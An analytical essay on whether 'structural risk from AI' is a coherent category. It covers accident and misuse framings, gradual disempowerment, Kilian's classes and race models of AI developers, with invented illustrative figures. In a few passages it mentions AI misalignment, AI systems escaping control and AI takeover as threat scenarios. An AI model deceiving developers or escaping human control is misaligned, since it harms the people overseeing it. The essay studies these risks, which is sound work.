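# Structural Risk from AI: Is the Category Too Vague, Too Broad or Unfalsifiable?

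## What structural risk from AI means

Structural risk from AI is the risk of harm that arises largely from the incentives and institutions in which people build and use AI, or from AI's effect on those incentives and institutions. Such harm can occur even when nobody is malicious, people act sensibly given their situation, and the systems work as intended. For example, an AI company may shorten its safety testing because its competitors have shortened theirs. Two armed forces may fear each other more because each now has weapons that react faster than any officer can.

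The idea entered the discussion of AI policy in February 2019 with *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to how analysts and journalists then commonly divided risks from AI into accidents and misuse. Remco Zwetsloot was a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Allan Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at the University of Oxford.

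### Accident risk and misuse risk

Accident risk is risk from an AI system behaving in ways its makers or users did not intend. The usual example is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and hits something. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from machine-learning systems, for instance when designers specify the wrong objective. People who work on accident risk therefore look for technical ways to make systems interpretable, so that humans have some insight into how a system reaches its outputs, and robust, so that an error or an unfamiliar situation does not lead to a catastrophic failure.

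Misuse risk is the risk that people will use an AI system for harmful or unethical ends. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mentioned deepfakes (realistic synthetic video, photographs or audio) made to disrupt politics, and drones that find their own targets and act as flying bombs. The remedies concern people and their access to the technology. One proposal was to review AI research before publication, much as specialists in other fields with both civilian and military uses have considered doing.

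Zwetsloot and Dafoe accepted that both ideas had been useful, but argued that an analyst who has only these two tends to examine the last step in a causal chain: the person who misused the technology, or the system that went wrong. Policy then concentrates on that step too, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culpable individuals. But the chain is often much longer. Before a system fails on the road, somebody has decided how much to test it, and somebody else has set the deadline. A government or a company could intervene in any of these earlier decisions.

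This point is about where analysts look, and it does not establish that the earlier steps matter more in any given case. Sometimes the last step is the best place to act. If a car's software mistakes a lorry for the sky, fixing the software is a good idea whatever the market pressures were.

### Structure and agency

The word "structural" comes from the social sciences, where structure means the lasting arrangements that limit or influence what people can choose, such as laws, markets, alliances and customs. Agency is the capacity of individuals to act and choose for themselves. Social scientists have long disputed which explains more of human behaviour. Zwetsloot and Dafoe borrowed the distinction, without trying to settle that dispute, because they thought talk of accidents and misuse had left out structure.

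Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Armies travelled by rail on interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. A government that merely feared attack had a reason to mobilise early, and its neighbours, who could not be sure of its motives, had a reason to do the same. On a prominent interpretation, the railways contributed to the outbreak and scale of a war that many participants entered for defensive reasons. The railways worked as intended, and nobody misused them. Historians and political scientists still debate how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged, so the example shows how a technology could cause harm in this way, but is weak evidence that the railways did.

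Asking what change would have prevented a harm clarifies the difference between structure and agency. People concerned with misuse imagine a malicious person having different motives or no access to the tool, while people concerned with accidents imagine a more patient or more competent engineer. In both cases, changing one agent's behaviour makes harm much less likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe instead assumed that in many situations the level of risk would stay about the same even if one agent behaved differently.

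They compared this to an avalanche. A particular event sets the snow moving, but it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep. Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone explained the practical reason in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that builds on the Lawfare article. Many different people might set off an avalanche, so preventing it by stopping individuals would require stopping every one of them. The comparison works only for risks with many possible triggers, and finding out whether a given risk from AI has them takes evidence about that risk.

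### How AI changes structures and how structures change AI

Zwetsloot and Dafoe turned the structural perspective into two questions: how AI affects people's environments and incentives, and how these in turn affect decisions about AI.

AI might change structures in ways that pressure decision-makers, including competent and well-meaning ones, to make harmful or risky choices. In 2019, for example, many analysts worried that AI would strengthen cyber attackers more than defenders. If that happened, a state could rely less on its own defences and would have more to gain from breaking into a rival's networks in advance. A rival that found the intrusion could not easily tell whether it was a precaution or the start of an attack. In a crisis, both sides would have reason to escalate quickly. Scholars call the underlying problem the cybersecurity dilemma. It existed before AI, and the claim is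 that AI could make it worse.

The article made a similar argument about nuclear deterrence and listed several economic mechanisms. AI may favour big companies if it increases returns to scale, meaning that firms produce more cheaply as they grow. It may also make replacing workers with machines more attractive, and make personal data easier to collect and sell, at a cost to privacy. Each of these claims depends on a fact about the technology, such as whether it helps attackers more than defenders. None of the harms requires an AI system to be present when it occurs. For example, AI could make a war more likely even if the two states fought it with entirely conventional weapons.

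*How structures change AI.* Existing institutions and rivalries can also make AI systems more dangerous. Military planners know that autonomous weapons may fail in unexpected ways, but these weapons act faster than people do, and that speed may seem essential against a capable opponent. The article quoted Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought that the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and left it at an operational disadvantage. Planners on the other side can reason the same way, and then both sides may deploy weapons that neither fully trusts. If one of those weapons later fires on the wrong target, investigators will correctly find a technical fault, but the weapon was in service because of the rivalry. Zwetsloot and Dafoe made the same kind of argument about a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018.

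Within a country, a legislature or court can change everyone's incentives at once through regulation and legal liability, though regulators often lack money and expertise. No overarching authority can do this between countries, so states have to rely on agreements. Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as evidence that such agreements have sometimes worked between rivals, at least for a while.

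Later writers kept the two questions and added to them. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) distinguished structural causes, causes within AI systems, and feedback loops between the two. Autonomous weapons would be an example of a feedback loop, because rivalry leads one side to deploy them, their speed gives the other side more to fear, and the rivalry grows.

### A perspective and a category

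Zwetsloot and Dafoe used "structural" in two ways, and much of the later dispute depends on the difference. They mostly wrote of a structural *perspective*, a way of examining any risk by asking how incentives and institutions contribute to it. They wanted it to complement the study of accidents and misuse. But near the end of the article they also wrote of "structural risks" in the plural, as though these were things one could count.

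Clarke and Whittlestone treated structural risk as a perspective rather than a category. They argued that it makes no sense to ask what proportion of the risk from AI is structural, since one can examine every risk in this way. It does make sense to ask how important structural causes are for a particular risk, or how far a change in incentives would reduce it. Their examples overlap with the older categories of misuse and accident. For instance, if language models make misinformation easy to mass-produce, people who want to deceive the public have more reason to produce it, trust in online information declines, and societies find it harder to coordinate in an emergency. This example involves both misuse and a change in incentives. Clarke and Whittlestone accepted that one could still define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, but said it would have "vague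 boundaries".

Other writers have used the category anyway. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a legal paper, listed "accident, misuse, and structural risks" and cited the Lawfare article for the last of them. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Dafoe, considered how artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of mental tasks, could cause severe harm. They divided the risks into four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misalignment and mistakes cover much of what earlier writers called accidents. In *misalignment* the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and in *mistakes* it causes harm without knowing that it will. They define structural risks as harms that arise from the interaction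 of several people, organisations or AI systems, and that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented.

Shah and colleagues added that these areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive" and are not meant as a categorisation. They described structural risks as "a much bigger category" than the others. They left these risks out of the paper's scope, arguing that each often needs its own approach and that many call for new norms or institutions, which a developer can hardly supply.

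The term's two uses, as a perspective and as a kind of risk, face different objections. A perspective can be unhelpful but not false. Someone who claims that structural risk is a distinct kind of risk, that it is large and that governments should spend money on it may well be wrong, and has to say which risks count as structural.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most developed theory of a structural risk in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's labour and participation, and that AI may remove this need. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. But firms also need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas and customs survive only if people adopt them. This dependence limits how badly a system can treat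 people before it begins to fail. If AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for human work and thought in almost every role, the limit weakens, and people lose much of the leverage they could have used to restore it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could end up permanently unable to command resources or influence outcomes, which they regard as an existential catastrophe even if it arrives slowly.

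A government that needs an educated workforce and a motivated army has a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues draw on historical research in which these needs partly explain the growth of schooling and political rights. A government that lived mainly on taxes from AI companies' profits would have less reason to provide either. Similarly, companies have a reason to produce what people want because people spend their wages on it. Labour has received around 60 per cent of US national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of that output. If people lost their wages, companies would lose much of this reason, unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale.

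The theory relies on competition. A company that insists on close human oversight loses ground to one that hands its decisions to AI, and the same pressure operates elsewhere in society. The theory does not require an AI system that seeks power or a sudden jump in capabilities. It involves both of the questions from 2019, because competition drives the adoption of AI and adoption then changes the institutions. For the same reason, Kulveit and colleagues hold that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent the outcome.

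The figures for wages and consumption show that today's economy depends on people, but not that this dependence is ending or what would follow if it did. No one has observed an advanced society that can do without human labour, so the central step of the theory is an inference from how institutions have behaved so far. The theory has nevertheless been taken seriously, and it is still debated. A version appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025 under the title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in this theory and in a related scenario by Kasirzadeh.

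Structural risk is different from systemic risk, although *Gradual Disempowerment* uses the word "systemic" in its subtitle. In finance, systemic risk means risk that spreads through a whole system, as when one bank's failure brings down others. In the European Union's AI Act, it is a legal category tied to the most capable general-purpose models. It depends on what a model can do and how far its effects reach, regardless of whether the harm comes from misuse, malfunction or incentives.

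### The five charges

Critics have raised five objections to the idea of structural risk. The first is that it has no clear boundaries, because incentives lie behind nearly every accident and misuse. The second is that it includes ordinary social change, so any shift in jobs, markets or habits that involves AI can count as a danger. The third is that it cannot be refuted, because a believer can take visible decline as confirmation and dismiss apparent prosperity as hiding the same decline. The fourth is that it cannot guide action, because a problem rooted in everyone's incentives gives policymakers no obvious place to start. The fifth is that it excuses developers. Rohin Shah touched on this worry in a comment on David Krueger's *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, where he observed that "structural", unlike "accident", suggests that no particular person was at fault.

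## Whether the category has clear boundaries

The first objection to structural risk as a category is that it has no clear boundaries. If incentives contribute to nearly every harm from AI, we seem to learn very little about a harm by calling it "structural".

This objection combines three possible faults. A term is *vague* if it has borderline cases, *ambiguous* if it has several meanings, and *broad* if it covers many things. "Structural risk" has all three faults to some degree, but each causes a different problem and needs a different solution.

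### Vagueness, ambiguity and breadth

A word can have clear cases even if its boundaries are vague. Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, gave the example of "bald". Picasso was clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly was not, but some people fall in between because the concept doesn't specify an exact number of hairs. "Vehicle" is also vague. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that a car clearly counts as a vehicle, while people disagree with each other, and even with themselves, about whether an elevator does.

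Some cases are clearly structural, some clearly are not, and others fall between. Rivalry plainly matters when two states deploy weapons that neither trusts because each expects the other to do so. Incentives seem to have little to do with it when a programmer with no deadline and no competitors mistypes a number. The fatal Uber crash of 2018 falls between these cases. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone write that engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried it would make the car seem overcautious compared with competitors' vehicles. They saw both competitive pressure and some incompetence in that decision.

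Some critics argue that because the category has no sharp boundary, everything is structural. This resembles the sorites paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* illustrates with the word "child". A one-day-old human is a child, and a human who is a child one day is still a child the next. Repeat that step often enough and a hundred-year-old is a child. Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong in this reasoning, but they agree that the conclusion is false. Similarly, we cannot conclude that every accident is structural merely because incentives contribute a little to each one and nobody can say how much they must contribute to make an accident structural.

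The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates doubtful cases that more information would settle from those that no information could settle. Suppose investigators of an accident do not know whether the company shortened its tests because of a rival's launch or because a manager was careless. Emails and interviews might tell them. But if they know everything about the decision and find that both contributed, any remaining doubt about whether to call the accident structural is about the term. Much of the uncertainty about real cases probably comes from missing information, so a better definition would not remove it.

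Ambiguity is easier to repair. "Child" can mean anyone's offspring or a young person, and a speaker can simply announce which they mean. Trouble comes when the meaning changes halfway through an argument. The Stanford entry has a deliberately silly example: no child should work, every person is someone's child, so no one should work. A similar mistake is possible with "structural":

- Every risk from AI is structural, since incentives contribute to it.
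- Structural risks need new institutions, since no single developer can prevent them.
- Therefore every risk from AI needs new institutions.

In the first line, "structural" refers to a perspective that one can take on anything, but in the second it refers to a particular kind of risk, so the conclusion does not follow even if both lines are true.

The two meanings have already been confused in the literature. Kilian cites Clarke among researchers who hold that "most AI risks are inherently structural". But in their post, Clarke and Whittlestone reject claims about how much of the risk is structural.

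A category can be broad without being vague. "Prime number", for example, covers infinitely many numbers and has no borderline cases. But people often say "vague" when they mean "too general", including in some complaints about structural risk. The more general a claim is, the more likely it is to be true and the less informative it is. "AI creates structural risks" is almost certainly true but not very informative. The more specific claim that AI will help states find each other's hidden nuclear weapons, and that this will make nuclear war more likely, could easily be false, but a defence ministry could investigate it.

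People who use "structural" as a perspective can tolerate vagueness, because they only need to ask what incentives contributed to a risk. Ambiguity can mislead anyone who uses the term in an argument. Breadth mainly hurts people who want to set priorities, because they can't use a label that covers monopolies, surveillance and nuclear war to decide where to begin.

Researchers sort AI risks in many ways. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) cites a finding by the research group MIT FutureTech that at least 74 frameworks exist, so disagreement about categories is not unique to structural risk. Vague boundaries cause the most trouble when researchers want to count the incidents in each category. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), researchers instructed a language model to put each incident into one of seven areas, such as system failures or socioeconomic harms, "without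 overlap". Under this rule, a borderline incident must go into a single area, so small differences in judgement will change the totals.

The rule also creates a problem unrelated to vagueness. Categories can overlap and still be clear, as "doctor" and "parent" do. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of incidents reported in the news, allows for this by letting an incident have several subject labels, but it gives each incident only one causal label. That label records whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the cause was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. None of the eight possible combinations records incentives, so a researcher who used the causal labels to look for structural causes would find none, whatever pressures the companies had been under.

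### What "mostly structural" would mean

Clarke and Whittlestone wrote their post because people were using "structural risk" to mean somewhat different things. They thought this was harmless when someone only wants to point out that technology can cause harm without malice or incompetence. The ambiguity matters when someone claims that a certain share of existential risk is structural, or that work on structural risk deserves more money. Those claims depend on knowing which risks are structural, and the general point about how technology can cause harm doesn't determine that.

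The post nevertheless describes two groups of risks that the perspective highlights. The first is *AI risks with structural causes*, such as the Uber crash and the spread of language models that people then use for misinformation. Researchers published those models partly to gain a reputation or meet publication requirements. The second is *non-AI risks partly caused by AI*. For example, AI might speed up advances in biotechnology that somebody then uses to do great damage, or help a state find and sabotage a rival's nuclear launch sites.

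Some of these examples are partly accidents or misuse, but others involve neither malice nor incompetence. Competent companies might have to hand more and more control to AI to stay competitive, or AI might make very large firms so efficient that markets become monopolies.

Clarke later became less keen on the scheme, writing in a comment under the post that it mostly introduces "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". He suggested simply remembering that things can go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, often in combination. He added that one could call a risk structural if it is "mostly" due to incentives, but that it is unclear what "mostly" means.

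To say that incentives account for most of a risk, one has to divide the risk among its causes, and often there is no single way to do so. This is a more serious problem than ordinary borderline cases. Suppose, using invented figures, that a self-driving car project has a 10 in 1,000 chance of a fatal crash during a year of testing. Without commercial pressure, the chance would be 2 in 1,000. With the pressure but more careful engineers, it would be 1 in 1,000. Removing the pressure would therefore eliminate 80 per cent of the risk, and making the engineers more careful would eliminate 90 per cent. These shares add up to 170 per cent because either change would prevent many of the same crashes, so commercial pressure and carelessness can each be said to account for most of the risk.

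Clarke and Whittlestone's alternative question helps here, whereas a stricter definition of "mostly" would not. They ask how far a change in incentives would reduce the risk, compared with other measures. In the invented example, changing incentives would reduce it by 80 per cent and better engineering by 90 per cent. A company can use these numbers, together with the cost of each change, without deciding whether the crash was structural. The question has an answer, although the real numbers may be very hard to estimate.

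Someone else in the discussion made the opposite objection, that the post was still too willing to call the Uber crash an accident. The engineers, this commenter thought, had probably realised that disabling the brake would make the car less safe. Clarke agreed that it was not simply an accident, and said he should have written that it "can partly be described as an accident". The discussion also includes a scale borrowed from law, which runs from intent, through known side effects, recklessness and negligence, to accidents that nobody could have expected. This scale describes the engineers' conduct better than a choice between misuse and accident. But it ranks what a person knew or should have known, and does not explain why engineers at several companies might face the same temptation.

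The same commenter found the distinction between the post's two groups "quite valuable" and hoped that people would adopt it widely. There is a good case for this, because the distinction depends mainly on whether AI plays a part in the harmful event itself or only changed the conditions beforehand. People can often find that out, and the answer does not depend on how much incentives contributed. The answer also affects which precautions would help. Better testing of a car's software could prevent a crash. But if AI-assisted surveillance makes a government fear for its nuclear weapons and a war follows, testing the software for faults would not have helped, because it worked.

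This distinction also has borderline cases. When misinformation written by language models weakens a society's response to an emergency, AI is involved in producing the misinformation but not in the response. The case doesn't need to be classified exactly, as long as it is clear that a government could act on the models, on the sources of public information, or on both.

### Kilian's three classes

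Kilian made the most detailed attempt to turn the perspective into a classification. He added a third group to Clarke's two and sorted structural risks by what comes before the immediate danger.

*Antecedent structural causes* are social conditions that lead to a danger from AI. Competition may push a developer to release a model before testing it thoroughly. Kilian also includes the norms of open-source software. Programmers are used to publishing their work for anyone to use and modify, and if they treat powerful models the same way, hostile states and criminals get those models too.

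*Antecedent AI system causes* begin with the technology. Kilian's main example is the software that selects what people see on social media, which he believes has made opinions more extreme and weakened the shared stock of facts that democracies rely on. He also cites the use of AI to design a biological weapon.

*Deleterious feedback loops* are cycles in which social conditions and technology keep making each other worse. In Kilian's account, Chinese efforts to join civilian and military research increased American distrust, and the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The restrictions encouraged a black market and sped up China's own chip development, which gave both sides more reason to compete.

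The classes help to organise an explanation. Without them, an analyst studying the release of an unsafe model might overlook the competition behind it, or how a new capability increased that competition. But analysts cannot use the classes to tell which risks are structural, because it is hard to find anything they exclude.

Every danger from AI has some earlier social or technical cause, and Kilian sets no minimum for how important that cause must be for the danger to count as structural. Kilian lists designing a biological weapon, a standard example of misuse, under AI system causes, and releasing an unsafe model, a standard example of an accident, under structural causes. Even the mistake of the programmer who mistyped a number, with no deadline and no competitors, could count if, for example, the program was built on a model that someone else had published under open-source norms.

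The feedback-loop class is also hard to separate from the other two. Kilian writes that "all structural risks involve complex feedback loops", so every risk in the other classes shares the feature meant to distinguish this one. He adds that the loop can be a defining feature of some risks, but this raises a similar difficulty to "mostly". Kilian himself calls the classification "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", accepts that structural risks may be clearer as a perspective, and concludes that structural risks, accidents and misuse can all go "under the same umbrella".

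His definition does not narrow the category either, because it does not mention harm, which a definition of a risk has to do. It describes structural risks as "the dynamics that arise from the development and deployment of advanced AI technology" within society, including chains of events, incentives and inequalities of power. Such dynamics can be good, bad or neutral. If machine translation leads two countries to trade more, that is a chain of events arising from the deployment of AI, but it is not obviously a risk.

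Kilian also proposes an index that would score countries or organisations on how quickly AI is spreading, how far they have built it into commerce and defence, how well they govern it and how much they depend on it. Scores could replace a yes-or-no category with degrees. But they would measure conditions in a society, and Kilian notes that they "do not quantify any specific risk directly". A country's high score for dependence on AI would not show whether a particular accident there was structural.

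Someone who needs a category can choose its boundary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one should ask whether the boundary is simple, useful, and fits how people already use the word. There is no point in asking whether it is true of the borderline cases, since there is no way to establish this.

A simple boundary would include only harms that involve neither malice nor incompetence. Monopolies and weakened nuclear deterrence could then count, but the Uber crash would not, although writers have used it as an example of structural influence since 2019. This boundary would also discourage analysts from looking for the incentives behind incompetence, and looking for them was a large part of the original idea.

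It might be better to call a risk structural if some specified, feasible change in incentives would reduce it by at least half. That threshold is arbitrary, much like eighteen as the age of adulthood. But the rule still covers the familiar examples, allows a risk to be both structural and accidental, and requires anyone who uses the label to name the change they have in mind. It also excludes cases such as the typing mistake. Its weakness is that somebody has to estimate the reduction. Shah and colleagues draw the line differently, based on what changing a single actor would achieve.

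### The same trouble with gradual disempowerment

A specific theory might avoid these problems. Kulveit and colleagues proposed a mechanism in which institutions that no longer need people serve them less well. Jan Kulveit keeps to it in his short summary in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*.

"Gradual disempowerment" can mean the theory in the paper of that name or, literally, any slow loss of human power. In an online discussion among people who work on AI safety, one participant worried that writers often intend the literal meaning while readers think of the theory. The proposed remedy was to write "disempowerment which is gradual" for the literal meaning. The participant also feared that people who share only the phrase might think they agree on much more, and so overestimate the support for any one idea.

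Another participant replied that people would probably end up using the literal meaning whatever anyone did, and that such clarifications never end. One person may think a change must take more than ten years to count as gradual, while another thinks five is enough. "Disempowerment" may mean losing all power or only a significant amount.

The reply is right about "gradual", but it conflates vagueness with ambiguity. The term is vague because people could argue forever about how slow a change must be. It is also ambiguous, since a writer could mean either the paper's theory or any slow loss of power, but the writer can settle that in a single clause. The word "disempowerment" also needs care. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales draws on philosophical work about power to distinguish several senses in which an AI takeover could disempower humanity.

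The people who wrote the paper have not kept to one meaning of "gradual disempowerment". In 2026 David Krueger, one of them, published a list of ten ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment or arguing for it. He observed that the paper both introduces a concept and argues that it could lead to catastrophe, and that people tend to mix the two up. He did not offer the ten as rival definitions, and he had doubts about some of them. The table compares each with the paper's argument.

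| Way of understanding the term | Relation to the paper's argument |
|---|---|
| 1. AI replaces people, as many AI companies intend | The starting point of the argument, though Krueger's version ends with humans ceasing to exist |
| 2. Companies and governments do not care about people for their own sake | The main argument |
| 3. Capitalism is to blame | A wider criticism of society that does not depend on AI |
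| 4. One underlying failure, the "meta-crisis", drives all modern crises | A wider criticism of society that does not depend on AI |
| 5. Information technology rewards measurement, mass persuasion and concentrated power | A separate process, which can happen while people still have jobs |
| 6. Evolution will favour AI over humans | A more general version of the argument from competition |
| 7. Competition makes people delegate even to AI that they do not trust | Explains why adoption continues |
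| 8. The pursuit of money or power replaces the goals that it was meant to serve | Explains why competition leads somewhere nobody wanted |
| 9. Gradual loss of power and sudden AI takeover are ends of a spectrum | Compares scenarios without explaining them |
| 10. People lose their skills by relying on AI | A separate process that may contribute |

The first, second, sixth, seventh and eighth fit together well. Companies and governments pursue profit or security, competition makes them use whatever works best, and if AI works better than people, it replaces them. The appeal to evolution is the boldest of these, since it would apply to any competitor more capable than humans, whatever institutions were in place.

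Blaming capitalism or the meta-crisis is consistent with the paper, but neither is a version of its theory, because both describe problems that existed before AI and might continue without it. Krueger was unsure what people mean when they criticise capitalism in this way, and pointed out that communist governments have killed millions of their own citizens. The paper's argument covers governments as well as companies, so replacing private firms with state ones would not obviously address it.

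The conflict is sharpest over information technology. Krueger wrote that this process does not need advanced AI and is arguably already under way through advertising, corporate media and money in politics, so it is unclear how far back to date its start. The paper's theory is that people keep some protection as long as institutions need them. If advertising and political money can disempower people who still work, pay taxes and vote, then either that protection is weaker than the theory suggests or the two accounts concern different kinds of power.

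Loss of skill is also independent of the paper's mechanism. People could keep all their skills and still lose their jobs to something cheaper. They could also become worse at critical thinking while employers still needed them for other work. Krueger said he did not fully understand or accept the concern about loss of skill, or see how it would lead to a total loss of power.

Many people contrast "gradual disempowerment" with an AI system seizing power. Krueger thinks both could happen together, because competition might encourage companies to hand over control and to race recklessly towards systems that then escape control. The paper's theory allows for this, but a definition based on the contrast would exclude it.

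All ten could therefore be true at once, but they describe different events. This matters most when someone looks for evidence. A study showing that office workers write worse after a year of using AI would support the concern about skills, but it would be almost no evidence about whether governments still need taxpayers. Someone who cited it as evidence of "gradual disempowerment" would have to say which claim it supported.

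How people describe the problem can also affect which remedies they consider. One reader of Krueger's list noted that many of the same problems could be called failures of human safety, since people build dangerous technology for profit. If AI systems behaved like that, the reader argued, we would try to take their power away. Someone who sees the problem as disempowerment will want to keep humans in control, while someone who sees it as unsafe human behaviour may first ask how humans could better use the control they have. Others treat the paper more as a way of looking at familiar dangers than as a separate theory. Tom Davidson, for example, called it "a nice lens" in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*.

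## Testing for structure by changing one actor's behaviour

Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that changing one agent's behaviour often leaves the risk about the same. An analyst can check whether this holds for a particular risk with the *single-actor test*, which compares two interventions. The first makes a single actor, such as a company, much more careful. The second changes every actor's incentives at once, for instance through a law that makes each of them pay for the damage it causes. The risk is structural to the extent that the first intervention does little to reduce it and the second does a lot.

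The test needs both halves. If neither intervention would help, the analyst learns that the risk is hard to prevent but nothing about its causes.

### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 20 companies are developing a dangerous kind of AI. Each has a 20 per cent chance of taking a disastrous shortcut, and what one company does has no effect on the others. The chance that all 20 avoid disaster is 0.8 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 1.2 per cent. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore 98.8 per cent. With n developers and a probability p for each, the formula is:

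1 − (1 − p)^n

If one company becomes perfectly careful, the other 19 still produce a risk of 98.6 per cent. If a new law instead cuts every company's chance to 1 per cent, the risk falls to 18.2 per cent.

| Developers | Risk at the start | One developer perfectly careful | Every developer's chance cut to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 1% |
| 2 | 36% | 20% | 2% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 59.0% | 4.9% |
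| 20 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 18.2% |

With two developers, reforming one removes almost half the risk. Each developer is just as reckless in the second row as in the last. A risk can therefore be more or less structural, depending on how many actors matter.

If n developers each have an independent chance p of causing a disaster, reforming one lowers the total risk by p(1 − p)^(n−1), the chance that this developer would have caused a disaster and no other would. When p is very small, that is about 1/n of the total. For example, if twenty developers each have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is about 2.0 per cent, and reforming one lowers it to about 1.9 per cent.

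The number of companies can be misleading if their risks differ. Suppose one company has a 90 per cent chance of causing a disaster and the other 19 have a 0.1 per cent chance each. The total risk is about 90 per cent, and reforming the reckless company reduces it to 1.9 per cent. An analyst should therefore apply the test to the actor whose reform would help most.

The result also depends on how large a change in incentives the analyst imagines. A weak law that cut each company's chance from 20 to 15 per cent would leave the risk across all 20 companies at 96 per cent.

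### When the developers' dangers are connected

The formula holds only if the developers' disasters are independent. Suppose instead that they all rely on the same safety tool, which has a 20 per cent chance of containing a fatal flaw. Either they all cause a disaster or none does, so the risk is 20 per cent however many developers there are. If one of two developers stops using the tool, the risk remains 20 per cent, because the other would still cause a disaster if the tool were flawed. The total risk is lower than the formula gives, but reforming one developer reduces it by even less than if the disasters were independent.

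*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) analyses a contest of this kind, in which each player decides how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger and the player more likely to win, but beyond some unknown point the technology destroys everyone. Because that point is the same for all players, only the loosest player's choice affects the risk. If two companies are equally loose and one becomes stricter, the risk does not change, and the stricter company becomes less likely to win. A risk with only two actors can therefore pass the single-actor test completely.

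One player's motives can still matter a great deal. In Polborn's model, the players all end up with equally loose restrictions, and the tightest restrictions they can sustain depend only on the player who most wants to win. If that player cared less about winning, everyone could settle on tighter ones. An analyst therefore has to say whether "reforming" an actor means changing what it does while its rivals' behaviour stays the same, or changing what it wants and letting everyone adjust.

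The model also shows that having more developers can reduce the danger. A small advantage is less likely to be enough to beat nineteen rivals than one, so players have less reason to loosen their restrictions. Suppose the benefit of winning is a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe, and the contest strongly favours the strongest player. Polborn's formula then gives a risk of about 42 per cent with two players and 12 per cent with twenty. But Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that more firms make the race riskier. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed.

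The formula also assumes that any of the developers can cause the disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a 2016 race model by Armstrong and colleagues in which only the winner's level of safety matters. If 20 companies are equally likely to win, and each would have a 20 per cent chance of causing disaster if it won, the risk is 20 per cent. Making one company perfectly safe reduces the risk to 19 per cent. If that company's caution keeps it from winning, the risk returns to 20 per cent because a less careful company wins instead.

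### Whether a rival replaces an actor who abstains

People in the AI industry often argue that if their company slowed down, a rival would press ahead. Clarke and Whittlestone compared their avalanche with many triggers to what Andrew Critch calls a "Robust Agent-Agnostic Process", roughly a process that leads to the same result whoever takes part.

In the earlier example, two developers each have a 20 per cent chance, and the total risk is 36 per cent. If one becomes perfectly careful and the other takes advantage by raising its chance to 36 per cent, the total stays the same. If the other instead feels less hurried and halves its chance, the total falls to 10 per cent. So the second developer's reaction can matter more than the first one's reform.

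There are reasons to expect some rivals to slow down. Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this description, partly on the grounds that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, restraint should reduce the pressure on them to race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. They concluded that people can make unsafe choices because of their opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, as well as their own appetite for risk. This supports the idea that one side's conduct affects the other's, but volunteers facing a single opponent are a weak guide to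 how a company with several competitors and impatient investors would behave.

Whether a rival follows also depends on what it can see. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce a model of two firms whose research could cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If the danger is small compared with the profits from further development, each firm continues whatever the other does. If the danger is large, each prefers to stop as long as the other does too.

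In the dangerous case, a firm that sees its rival stop will stop too, so one firm's decision can end the race. But if each firm would learn too slowly that the other had stopped, or strongly suspects that the other would never stop, both can keep racing until there is a disaster.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, and only restraint is stable when it is high. At intermediate levels either can persist, depending on what the firms expect of each other. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems. Two industries with the same profits and dangers could therefore give different results in the single-actor test if firms in one can observe each other better.

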